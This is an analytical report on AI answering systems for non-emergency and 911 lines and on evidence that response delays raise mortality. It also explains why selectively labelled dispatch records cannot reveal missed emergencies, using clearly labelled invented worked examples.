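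The centre had also hoped that dispatchers could concentrate more on 911. They answered 98.2% of 911 calls within 20 seconds in 2025, compared with 98.1% in 2024, when Ava was running for only the last few weeks. The 2024 rate left little room for improvement, and the figure doesn't measure how tired or hurried dispatchers were once they had picked up.

### 149 calls passed on

Ava started work during a violent windstorm. In the first 48 hours the line received about 2,500 calls, three times the usual number, FOX 13 Seattle reports. Ava sent 400 callers an automated text about utilities and transferred 149 calls to dispatchers as potential emergencies. One came from a woman whose husband, who had an underlying health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors. Without Ava, she would probably have waited a long time in the non-emergency queue.

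The 149 calls are the ones in which Ava suspected an emergency. Even if 100 of them turned out to be real emergencies, we would not know how many emergencies were among the other 2,351.

| Emergencies Ava did not pass on | All emergencies | Share that Ava passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 25 | 125 | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but the news story would have been the same for every row. Even in the last row, only about 4% of the calls that Ava kept would have been emergencies. A higher count of transfers would not prove that Ava was catching a larger share of emergencies, because it could also come from more emergencies or more false alarms. Emergencies reported to a non-emergency number have no registry of their own, unlike cardiac arrests in Copenhagen.

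Snohomish County asked police officers, deputies and firefighters to email the centre if they experienced anything unexpected with an incident from Ava, and it planned a survey for the public. But responders can report only on incidents they attend, not on calls where the dispatcher sent nobody. The survey could reach those callers, but the ones who fared worst may be the least likely to fill it in.

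### How far AI has spread

*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with centres that are only considering it. The survey polled individuals, so a large centre could have been counted more than once. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and answering non-emergency lines.

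Centres already use it for all of these, and to reduce background noise and review dispatchers' work, according to a 2025 overview by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40% of calls to the administrative lines. Aurelian says Ava is in use in about 15 states. Another AI assistant is due to launch in Utah on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

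Some of these systems go further than the one in New Orleans and hang up on the caller. Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, describes one in Arlington County, Virginia, where he is an operations manager. If a caller on the non-emergency line confirms that they are calling about a storm and accepts a link to a reporting page, the software texts the link and disconnects. Callers can opt out at several points, and a greeting tells anyone with an emergency to dial 911. But a person reporting a fallen tree may not think to mention that it has brought down a power line. Kane counts 74,601 of these automated interactions, for storms and other matters, in under nine months. He treats them as work saved and does not track what happened to the callers.

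### The case for letting software answer

Waiting for a human to answer can be dangerous too. A family in DeKalb County, Georgia, told WSB-TV that they spent more than 40 minutes on hold with 911 while their home burned. At a centre in Washington State, 1,603 911 calls (9%) ended before anyone answered in September 2025, according to CRESA's *Directors Report* (2025). Some of those callers had presumably misdialled, but others may have given up waiting during a real emergency. In October, the centre began looking for an AI system to handle its non-emergency calls.

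Hiring more people would also shorten the queues, but New Orleans has struggled to fill the posts it has. Software that answers at once can keep callers from giving up, and callers who speak little English may not have to wait for an interpreter, though the software could misunderstand them. Tyler (2026) warns that speech recognition may fail with strong accents or dialects (*New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, the corrected version of the Shreveport Times story). The district says it trained its tool on local 911 recordings and that the tool transfers callers it can't understand to a person.

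A limited search found no independent evaluation of Carbyne's tool or Ava, and no documented case in which someone was harmed after either one kept an emergency from a dispatcher. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, because people have to suspect the software before they can complain about it. New Orleans doesn't explicitly tell callers that they are speaking to AI, although GovTech says the voice is obviously not human. In neighbouring Kitsap County, Ava introduces itself as an "automated assistant", according to KIRO 7.

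Kitsap's callers also have more to lose from a mistake. Bainbridge Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026) reports that all their calls went to 911 until May 2026, when the county opened its first non-emergency line and had Ava answer it. In Snohomish County, Ava replaced a long wait for a dispatcher, so even an imperfect system could leave callers better off. A Kitsap resident who isn't sure whether their problem is an emergency would previously have reached a person at 911, but may now call Ava's line instead.

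## What waiting does to callers: evidence from whole populations

Nobody can say whether a faster ambulance would have saved Pamela Hogan in Seattle, or Ruth, the invented caller with the aching back. The average effect of delay is easier to establish. If some callers wait longer for reasons unrelated to how ill they are, and they die at a higher rate, the delay probably caused the extra deaths, even if nobody can tell which deaths those were.

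### Why a fast response can look deadly

Comparing death rates after fast and slow responses doesn't show how much waiting harms patients, because dispatchers send help fastest to the sickest. Suppose a slow response raises everyone's risk of dying by a fifth, from 20% to 24% for gravely ill patients and from 1% to 1.2% for mildly ill ones. Mildly ill patients who waited would still die far less often than gravely ill patients who got help quickly.

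| | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 900 patients, 180 deaths | 100 patients, 24 deaths |
| Mildly ill | 100 patients, 1 death | 900 patients, 11 deaths |
| All patients | 181 of 1,000 died (18.1%) | 35 of 1,000 died (3.5%) |

Patients who got the fast response died five times as often, even though it lowered the risk of death for each of them. This is confounding, because severity affects both how fast the crew comes and whether the patient dies. Researchers can adjust for the severity in the records, but a dispatcher may have hurried because of something nobody wrote down, such as the way the patient was breathing.

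Wilde (2013), in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?*, argues that this is why medical research had generally found no link between response times and deaths. One such study, by Blanchard and colleagues, appears in slides from NASEMSO (2013), an association of American state ambulance officials. It covered 7,760 responses to calls with the two most urgent dispatch codes, Echo and Delta. Of the patients who waited eight minutes or more, 7.1% died, compared with 6.4% of those who waited less. After adjustment, the odds of death were 19% higher for the slower responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 47% higher. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on an eight-minute target. But the interval is also consistent with serious harm, and if crews hurried to the sickest patients in ways the data didn't capture, that harm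 would have looked smaller than it was.

A natural experiment avoids the problem by using delays with outside causes, such as a new technology, a closed road or a staff shortage.

### Gunshot alerts and 911 calls in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and streetlights. Its software uses machine learning to pick out sounds that may be gunfire and locate their source. A reviewer at the company checks the recording, and dispatchers then send police. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The alerts had the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls (Priority 1), and the same officers responded to both. Once all 12 districts had the system, it produced about 70 alerts a day, which took up roughly 75 hours of officers' time.

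Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how ShotSpotter affected people who phoned 911. Using difference-in-differences, they measured how much response times changed in a district after it adopted ShotSpotter, then subtracted the change over the same period in districts without it. If response times would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the remainder is the effect of ShotSpotter. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

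The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), which uses nearly 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022. Its main results also include 911 calls about gunfire, but the figures are almost the same. The average time before an officer set out was just under five minutes, and ShotSpotter added 64 seconds. The average time until an officer arrived was about 13 minutes, and ShotSpotter added 103 seconds. Arrests fell by about 2.3 per 1,000 calls, from an average of 25. Officers also became more likely to report finding nobody at the scene.

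Officers arrived 138 seconds later on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and 60 seconds later on better-staffed days. Arrivals were barely delayed on the daytime shift, which had the fewest alerts. This pattern is consistent with the alerts using up officers' time.

The main threat to the result is that Chicago put ShotSpotter in the districts with the most gun violence. The delays took several months to appear, and violence in the city began to rise in 2020, which could have slowed police in those districts anyway. Leaving out 2020 made little difference, and neither did adjusting for the number of calls and officers. But when Topper and Ferrazares compared only the districts that eventually adopted the system, the effect was no longer clear, so the finding depends on the comparison with less violent parts of the city. The arrival times are also incomplete, because officers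 didn't report their arrival on about 45% of calls, and missing reports became somewhat more common after ShotSpotter was introduced. The dispatch times, which don't have these gaps, also show a delay.

The 64-second figure is therefore more reliable than the 103-second one. Either delay could matter to patients as well as to victims of crime. Police reached calls for emergency medical services 69 seconds later, and Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to wait for police if the scene may be dangerous. Topper and Ferrazares did not measure what happened to those patients.

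The Chicago study measures the longer wait for callers further down the queue, which nobody measured in Copenhagen, though the Chicago callers were waiting for police. None of them could have known that an alert a few streets away had delayed the officer, and the record of any one call would not show it.

### The company's reply and the shutdown

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, denies that the system slows 911 responses. Its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), which answers an advocacy group rather than Topper and Ferrazares, argues that because the sensors detect gunfire nobody has reported, demand for police rises and less critical calls have to wait. This comes close to conceding that the system delays some calls, while defending the decision to rank them below the alerts. It doesn't fit the Chicago results, because the delayed calls there included those with the same priority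 as the alerts.

A better defence of ShotSpotter is that its alerts save people who have been shot. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026) cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab analysis that compared shootings near the boundaries between districts with and without the system. Overall, 17% of victims died, but the share was about four percentage points lower where ShotSpotter was in use. That would mean about 85 lives saved a year, although the Crime Lab put the chance of such a benefit at only about three in four.

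Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun crime victims, but a count of victims doesn't show whether more of them survived. *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (Miller, 2024) reproduces an interview in which Topper said he could not say much about victims whom ShotSpotter had detected, because data involving a private company is difficult to get. The system may well have saved some people who had been shot and delayed help for thousands of others.

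Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which let researchers test the effect of removing them. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police then reached Priority 1 calls, other than those about gunshots, 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had lost the sensors. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, supported the report, but some council members disputed its methods, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

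SoundThinking also criticized the analysis, with some justification. Response times had improved by 2.0 minutes in areas that never had sensors, so only 2.2 minutes of the improvement elsewhere could be due to the shutdown. The analysis also compared the spring and summer before the shutdown with the autumn and winter after it, and most of the difference between areas that had sensors and areas that never did appeared only in December. The result is in the same direction as Topper and Ferrazares's but adds little to it.

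### Heart attacks on marathon days

Marathons close roads to people who aren't taking part. Anupam Jena and colleagues used these closures to study patients aged 65 or over who went into hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 American cities between 2002 and 2012. They compared marathon days with the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after, and with nearby areas unaffected by the race.

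On marathon days, 323 of 1,145 patients (28.2%) died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% of 11,074 patients on the other days. The difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0) amounts to about 38 extra deaths among the 1,145 patients, though the true number could plausibly be as low as 8 or as high as 69. A doctor who read the files of all 323 patients who died could not tell which deaths were the extra ones.

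Race dates are unrelated to who is about to have a heart attack, so comparing race days with other days is less prone to confounding than most comparisons. Hospitals admitted about the same number of heart attack patients on race days as on other days, and the patients and their treatment were similar. Deaths on race days also rose among patients with at least five chronic illnesses, who are unlikely to have been running in the race.

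It is harder to say how much delay caused the deaths. Ambulances took 4.4 minutes longer to reach hospital on marathon mornings, but that can't be assumed to explain the whole increase, because about a quarter of the patients made their own way to hospital. Jena told Wood, in *Running a Risk*, that their delays were certainly longer than the ambulances', and TIME reported that they seemed to account for most of the extra deaths. Nobody recorded how long their journeys took. Medical Xpress (2017) also cautions that the findings don't prove that the street closures caused the deaths.

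The study includes patients who drove themselves, which is a weakness for a report on ambulance speed but makes it more relevant to diversion. A caller whom a dispatcher wrongly sends to a clinic or advises to rest is more like those patients than like someone in a slow ambulance.

### Distance from the ambulance base in Utah

Wilde used records of individual calls in Utah to study a source of delay that affects callers every day, the distance from each incident to the nearest ambulance agency's headquarters. Distance is an instrument, meaning something that changes the response time but should not otherwise change the patient's chance of dying. A dispatcher can hurry a crew because the patient sounds very ill, but the distance doesn't depend on how ill the patient sounds.

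As an invented example, suppose patients far from a base wait two minutes longer on average than those nearby, and 1.2% of them die instead of 1.0%. If distance affects mortality only through the wait, each extra minute adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of death, a relative increase of 10% over the nearby patients' risk. Doggett, Ragland and Felschundneff report that Wilde estimated a relative increase of 8% to 17% per extra minute, which would raise a 1% risk to between 1.08% and 1.17%.

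The weak point in Wilde's study is its assumption that distance affects patients' outcomes only through the wait. People who live far from an ambulance base may also live far from a hospital, drive on faster roads, or be older or poorer than people in town. If so, some of these groups would have had higher death rates even if ambulances had reached them just as quickly. Wilde also found that delay affected the likelihood of hospital admission but had no detectable effect on the procedures patients received there.

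Other researchers have tried different ways around the same problem. *Does Every Minute Really Count?*, a French study, uses only the time a crew spends on the road, though crews can still shorten this by driving faster to urgent calls. *It Could Be Worse...It Could Be Raining* uses rainfall to estimate that a one-minute delay adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of death. Dispatchers can't control rain, just as they can't control distance, but rain may itself cause accidents. These estimates are useful mainly because they have different weaknesses, so a fault in one is unlikely to explain them all.

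### Crews off sick in England

The University of Surrey's *NHS patients are more likely to die when ambulance crews are unexpectedly off sick* describes a recent English study that linked workforce records to hospital and death records for more than 11 million ambulance journeys to emergency departments between 2013 and 2018. When unexpected sickness among ambulance staff was higher than usual, deaths within 24 hours of reaching hospital rose by 0.78%. If that is a relative increase, it means about eight more deaths for every 1,000 that would have happened anyway. Planned absences had no comparable effect, presumably because managers could arrange cover.

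An increase this small could not be detected without millions of records, and something else could easily have caused it. Ambulance staff catch the same winter infections as their patients, so they may be off sick when patients are more seriously ill. The University of York reports that shortages had the greatest effect during busy winter periods, which is consistent with either the shortages or the infections causing the increase. A shortage can also harm patients without making them wait, for example if the remaining crews are exhausted.

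Studying only patients who reach hospital by ambulance creates another difficulty. If a service short of crews sends ambulances only to its sickest callers, these patients will be sicker on average. Their death rate would then rise even if nobody was harmed, so the data would exaggerate the harm. They would also omit callers who died at home because no crew was free, which would hide some of the harm.

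Reviews of individual cases can give a very different impression. HSJ's *'Significant ambulance delays' caused severe harm but no deaths, review says* reports that an external review of ambulance delays in the East of England concluded that nobody had died as "a direct consequence" of them, although some patients had suffered severe harm. The reviewers may have been right about every patient they examined, but a delay that slightly raises the risk for thousands of patients can kill several of them without being the clear cause of any one death.

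### Which patients can't wait

All these figures are averages over some patients for whom a minute is critical and many for whom an hour would make no difference. NAEMT's *Rethinking Emergency Medical Services*, a paper from an American association of ambulance staff, states that response times have little or no effect on outcomes in most calls, and that only 6.9% of patients need a potentially lifesaving intervention.

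Cardiac arrest is the clearest exception. *Modelling emergency response times for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest (OHCA) patients* cites research suggesting that a five-minute response could almost double survival when the crew had not witnessed the arrest. It is clearer that faster responses help than how much they help. *Timing is survival*, a Norwegian simulation, assumes that survival falls by a fixed percentage each minute. On that assumption, 98.5% of patients in Bergen would survive if callers rang ten minutes earlier, which is implausibly high for cardiac arrest.

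Delays of tens of minutes appear to raise the risk of dying from a heart attack. *Geographical Distribution of Emergency Department Closures and Consequences on Heart Attack Patients* studied American communities that lost their nearest emergency department. Where the closure added at least 30 minutes to the drive, patients were 6.6 percentage points more likely to die within 90 days than patients whose distance hadn't changed (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 10.7). The researchers attributed most of the increase to the delay rather than to the loss of specialist care.

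Waits of this length are common even when dispatchers rank a call correctly. In England, the average wait for the second most urgent category of call, which includes suspected heart attacks, was 35 minutes in January 2026, against a standard target of 18, according to NHS Providers. In the United States, one in 39 critical 911 calls waited half an hour or more by 2025, according to *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (Vohnoutka, 2026).

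The evidence on injuries is mixed. HealthDay (2019) reports that a study of 2,268 American counties found deaths from car crashes were 46% higher where ambulances typically took 12 minutes or more than where they took under seven. In Sweden, *Prehospital time intervals for trauma patients according to population density levels* found no link between prehospital time and mortality, even among the severely injured. But typical response times differed by only a few minutes between urban and rural areas, so the study was a weak test of whether delay affects survival. Neither study had a source of delay unrelated to the patients or places involved.

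A wrong low ranking is therefore harmless for most callers and very dangerous for a few. Suppose ten in every 1,000 diverted callers are having a heart attack, and diversion raises their risk of death by the 6.6 percentage points found in the study of closures. Diversion would then cause about two extra deaths per 3,000 callers. Washington's trial of its nurse line had roughly 3,000 callers in the nurse group, too few to distinguish two extra deaths from chance even if every patient had been traced.

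The real figure could be much higher, because a diverted caller may lose hours or days rather than 30 minutes. Per-minute estimates can't be extended to delays that long. Compounding Wilde's lower figure of 8% a minute over an hour would multiply the risk of death by about 100, which is far too high for most patients. Researchers would need to follow callers who waited that long or got no ambulance, and the studies of Chicago, the marathons, Utah and England were not designed to do that.

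## Why past records cannot show the missed emergencies

Most dispatch centres learn what was wrong with a patient only if they send a crew. A centre may keep records of millions of calls, but those records usually cannot show whether a patient who was not sent a crew was ranked too low.

Statisticians describe such an archive with three variables. X stands for the recorded features of a call, such as the patient's age and the caller's answers. The decision, D, is 1 if the dispatcher sent an ambulance and 0 if they diverted the caller. The patient's true need, Y, is 1 for a serious emergency and 0 otherwise. Every patient has a Y, but the service records it only when D = 1.

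*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if the judge releases him. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives examples from lending and medicine. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital may never find out whether a patient it didn't test had a heart attack.

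### From 23% to 100%

Suppose a service takes 100,000 calls in a year. Dispatchers send ambulances to 60,000 callers, and crews find that 12,000 of them are seriously ill. Dispatchers divert the other 40,000, and nobody records what happened to them. The service wants to know what share of all its serious emergencies got an ambulance.

If none of the 40,000 diverted callers was seriously ill, the system caught all 12,000 seriously ill callers, or 100%. If all of them were, it caught 12,000 out of 52,000, or 23%. The second figure is implausible, but the records would look the same in both cases. Ten more years of records would not help, because each year would add another 40,000 calls with no recorded outcome.

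The gap also affects accuracy figures for AI. Suppose a vendor runs its software over the 60,000 calls that have outcomes, and it flags 11,400 of the 12,000 serious ones. The vendor can truthfully report a sensitivity of 95%. Across all 100,000 calls, the sensitivity could be as low as 22% or as high as 99%. Both extremes assume that every diverted caller was seriously ill, with the software flagging none of them in the first case and all of them in the second. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that regulators who rely on figures from recorded cases may overestimate accuracy where it matters most.

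The same problem arises when comparing two programs. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population in which outcomes are known for only a quarter of the people, and half of those known outcomes are positive. One program always predicts yes and the other always predicts no, so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If all the hidden outcomes are positive, the first program is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all negative, the figures are reversed.

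### What the dispatcher heard

The usual statistical remedy is weighting. If dispatchers sent ambulances to one in five callers with a certain set of recorded answers, an analyst counts each of those patients five times, so each also stands in for four diverted callers. This works only if the four were as likely to be ill as the one, but dispatchers don't choose at random. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the features a model can use from the extra information people have, such as the details social workers pick up on the phone.

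Suppose 1,000 callers report an aching back and nausea. A hundred of them are audibly short of breath, and 40 of those are seriously ill. Of the other 900, 18 are seriously ill. Dispatchers send ambulances to all the breathless callers and to 100 of the others, two of whom turn out to be seriously ill, but nobody records the breathing. The records then show 42 emergencies among 200 ambulance patients. Scaling that up to all 1,000 callers gives an estimate of 210 emergencies, when the true number is 58. The estimate could also be too low, for example if dispatchers tended to divert people who stayed calm while dangerously ill.

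Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that missing information of this kind can reverse a model's ranking. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or a bypass. Among such patients they scored 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the researchers used the models to predict serious heart complications and deaths within 30 days among patients whom doctors had not tested, the scores were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

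Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal tracing usually gets an invasive examination only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among the patients examined, a normal tracing can therefore go with hidden disease, and a model given only the tracings learns to treat a normal one as a danger sign. Dispatch software trained on ambulance calls could make the same mistake. If callers who gave mild answers got an ambulance only when they sounded terrible, the software could learn that mild answers are a sign of danger.

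The models had to predict a different outcome in each group of patients, which could explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers also trained models on a Chinese data set and used them to predict the same 30-day outcome in the same untested patients. The models trained on heart attacks, including the kinds that show clearly on an ECG, scored about 0.7. One trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

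Schubert and colleagues also tried weighting in a simulation. It failed when they based the weights only on the model's inputs, but worked when they included everything that had influenced the decision to test. A dispatch service rarely has all of that information. Call recordings would help because they contain much of what the dispatcher heard, but a model like the one in Uppsala and Västmanland uses only typed notes and answers.

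### What it costs to narrow the range

An analyst who can't recover the missing outcomes can still make assumptions about them. The table applies several to the invented service.

| Assumption | Share of serious emergencies that got an ambulance |
|---|---|
| None | 23% to 100% |
| Diverted callers were seriously ill no more often than ambulance patients (20%) | 60% to 100% |
| Diverted callers were seriously ill at most a quarter as often (5%) | 86% to 100% |
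| Hospital admission is as good a sign of serious illness in diverted callers as in ambulance patients | 79% to 94% |
| Chance decides which dispatcher takes which call | 36% to 92% |

The first assumption after "none" is only that dispatchers do no worse than chance. That is reasonable for calls as a whole but could be wrong for a particular kind of call. In Uppsala, nurses' priorities predicted which ambulance patients a hospital would admit barely better than guessing.

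The next one is stronger, but somebody had to choose the "quarter". Rambachan and colleagues suggest also reporting the point at which a conclusion stops being true. If the invented service claims to reach at least 90% of serious emergencies, the claim is false if more than 3.3% of the diverted callers are seriously ill. Readers can then judge whether 3.3% is plausible. It isn't far-fetched, since 3.5% of the Yorkshire callers with suspected COVID-19 who got no ambulance died or needed organ support.

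The fourth row uses hospital admission as a proxy for serious illness, because the service can observe admission for every caller through record linkage. Suppose hospitals admitted 3% of the diverted callers within two days. Suppose also that the proxy was wrong for 5% of ambulance patients, because some were admitted without being seriously ill and others were seriously ill but never admitted. If the same error rate applies to diverted callers, between 2% and 8% of them were seriously ill. The figure is 8% if every admitted caller was seriously ill and another 5% were seriously ill but not admitted. It is 2% if none of the admitted callers was seriously ill, which accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points and leaves 2% who were seriously ill but not admitted. The weakness of this method is that the error rate may not be the same for diverted callers, who may die without reaching the hospital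 an ambulance would have taken them to.

A single figure requires the much stronger assumption that diverted callers were seriously ill exactly as often as ambulance patients with the same recorded features. Liu, Molinari and Velez can calculate exact results under this assumption, but it rules out the possibility that the dispatcher heard something relevant that is missing from the data. Without the assumption, they can still sometimes construct an alternative to an existing algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes were. A service could therefore sometimes learn that one program is better than another without learning how good either is.

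Another approach is to trust decisions on which all the staff agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, tried this with 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. Staff choose which reports to investigate, and only those reports have a record of whether a child was later placed outside the home. The researchers counted a report as correctly refused if staff had less than a 5% chance of investigating that kind of report.

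This method handles a case that weighting can't. If no caller with a stubbed toe ever gets an ambulance, there is no ambulance patient with that complaint to count several times, but few people would object to assuming that stubbed toes are not emergencies. The method goes wrong when all dispatchers make the same mistake. If they all expect a heart attack to involve chest pain, they will consistently divert people like Ruth, whose back ached, and the method will count each of them as correctly diverted. De-Arteaga and colleagues left such shared misconceptions to future work.

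Collecting some of the missing outcomes is safer than assuming them, and it doesn't take many. In Mansouri's experiments with loan records, recovering a well-chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes typically removed 61% of the uncertainty they caused.

### Lenient and strict dispatchers

The method in the last row of the table relies on disagreement between dispatchers. One dispatcher might have sent an ambulance to a caller whom another diverted. If calls are assigned to dispatchers at random, both speak to equally ill callers on average, so the calls handled by the one who sends more ambulances can reveal some of the emergencies the stricter one missed.

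Suppose two dispatchers receive the same mix of callers. Dispatcher A sends ambulances to 60 of every 100 callers, and crews find 12 serious emergencies, as in the invented service. Dispatcher B sends ambulances to 80 of every 100, and crews find 13. At least 13 of every 100 callers are therefore seriously ill, and at most 33 are, if all 20 callers B diverted were also seriously ill. So A reached between 36% (12 of 33) and 92% (12 of 13) of the serious emergencies. A also missed at least one per 100 callers, which A's own records could not show.

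Chen, Li and Mao (2025) prove in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that limits calculated in this way are the tightest possible without further assumptions. They also give a formula that produces an exact answer by dividing the extra emergencies by the extra ambulances. Here it gives 1 / 20, or 5%, which is impossible because A's crews alone found that 12% of callers were seriously ill. The formula gives the wrong answer because it assumes that the callers A and B disagree about are as ill as callers in general. In practice, both dispatchers would send help to the most obviously ill and disagree about the doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

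The method comes from research on courts. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with a lenient judge, whose many releases provide many outcomes to study. They use software to select the riskiest of the released defendants and treat them as detained, until the total jailed matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants get into trouble with how many of the stricter judge's released defendants do. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate that software could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people.

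A randomised trial was less favourable to the software. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave judges a risk score in some cases and not in others. The scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have been worse. The two studies don't contradict each other because they evaluated different algorithms, but the contrast resembles the one in Copenhagen between old recordings and live calls.

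Trials also have an advantage that old records lack. Suppose a service randomly shows AI prompts to dispatchers in 10,000 calls and hides them in another 10,000. Both groups should contain about the same number of serious emergencies. If crews find 1,200 in the group without prompts and 1,150 in the group with them, the prompts probably caused dispatchers to divert about 50 more emergencies, even though nobody knows how many were missed in total. (Chance could easily produce a gap of 50, so a real trial would need to be larger.)

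D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why this method works only for systems that actually made decisions. A researcher can replay software on old calls to see what it would have recommended. But if it would have sent an ambulance where the dispatcher didn't, the records don't show what would have happened had one been sent. The method also assumes that a decision about one caller doesn't affect others, which is doubtful when callers compete for the same ambulances.

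Dispatch suits leniency comparisons fairly well, since the next free dispatcher usually takes the next call. Researchers would have to compare dispatchers on the same shift, because callers at three in the morning may be more ill than callers at noon. But they can't use the method to learn about calls that every dispatcher diverts, and it weakens as dispatchers become more alike. If Seattle's prompts had made dispatchers more consistent, as intended, they would have reduced the differences the method depends on.

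### Deaths that nobody can single out

Even if a service traced every diverted caller, it would not know which of them a faster response would have saved, because only one of each caller's two potential outcomes ever happens. These outcomes are M(1), whether the caller dies after a prompt response, and M(0), whether the caller dies after a delay.

Suppose 10,000 callers wait too long and 500 of them (5%) die, while 4% die in a comparable group who got help promptly. How many of those 500 deaths the delay caused depends on how many other callers a delay can save.

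| | Delay never saves anyone | Delay saves as many people as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 400 | 0 |
| Die only after a delay | 100 | 500 |
| Die only after a prompt response | 0 | 400 |
| Survive either way | 9,500 | 9,100 |

Both columns give 500 deaths after a delay and 400 after a prompt response. The delay therefore caused at least 100 of the 500 deaths, or 20%. The share is exactly 20% if a delay never saves anyone. A prompt ambulance can kill a patient who would have survived a delay, for example through a crash or the wrong drug, but this must be rare. The second column is therefore far-fetched, and the true share is probably close to 20%. The same calculation for the heart patients on marathon days gives at least 12%.

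But as with the marathon patients, nobody can tell from the files which 100 deaths the delay caused.

This creates a serious problem in civil lawsuits, where the family usually has to show that the delay more likely than not caused the death. If the only evidence is that 20% of such deaths are due to delay, all 500 families would lose, and the service would pay nothing for about 100 deaths. If the delay had slightly more than doubled the death rate, all of them could win, including the many whose relatives would have died anyway. Some American states allow damages for a lost chance of survival, which fits the evidence better. Details about the patient can also change the odds, since a delay is much more likely to have mattered in a cardiac arrest than in an illness already beyond treatment. In the case of Pamela Hogan in Seattle, though, even the time of death was unclear.

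Case reviews can miss these deaths in the same way, as the East of England's review of ambulance delays may have done. Adding up each patient's chance of having been saved by faster help would give a better total than counting only the clear cases, but each chance is a guess. Researchers who predict neurological recovery face the same difficulty, because treatment decisions determine whose recovery they can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes using ordinary accuracy measures for the clear cases and expert guesses for the others, and calls those guesses "imperfect but clinically meaningful".

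Complaints are more useful for finding broken rules than for counting harm. An investigator can check whether a dispatcher skipped a question or an ambulance missed its response-time target without knowing what would have happened otherwise. But somebody has to complain first, and Ruth's daughter might not if she assumes that the heart attack began on the day she drove her mother to hospital. A family whose relative would have died anyway may also be just as likely to complain as one whose relative could have lived.

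### Software that learns from silence

The missing outcomes can do more damage when a service uses its records to retrain the software. Suppose 2,000 people a year call a service with an aching back and nausea, and 200 of them are seriously ill. In the first year, dispatchers send ambulances to 1,000 of these callers, chosen roughly at random, and divert the rest. Crews find 100 emergencies. The service then trains software on that year's records and counts every diverted call as a non-emergency, because nobody reported otherwise. The software therefore estimates that 100 in 2,000 such callers, or 5%, are seriously ill, when the true figure is 10%.

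The service divides its crews among the different kinds of call by allowing each kind five ambulances for every emergency in the previous year's records. It retrains the software every year.

| | Ambulances sent | Emergencies found | Emergencies diverted | Risk learned from the year's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, dispatchers alone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| Year 2, after the first training | 500 | 50 | 150 | 2.5% |
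| Year 3, after the second training | 250 | 25 | 175 | 1.25% |

Nothing in the records would alarm a manager. In all three years, 10% of the ambulance patients in this group are seriously ill, and every recorded emergency gets an ambulance. The service also appears to be saving hundreds of ambulance trips. Over the same period, the share of the group's emergencies, recorded or not, that get an ambulance falls from 50% to 12.5%.

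The example is deliberately extreme. If dispatchers could tell which of these callers were ill, they would find more of the emergencies with fewer ambulances, and the decline would be slower. There is also no public sign that the services in Copenhagen, Sweden or Seattle retrain their software in this way. Copenhagen's independent cardiac arrest registry would largely prevent the problem there.

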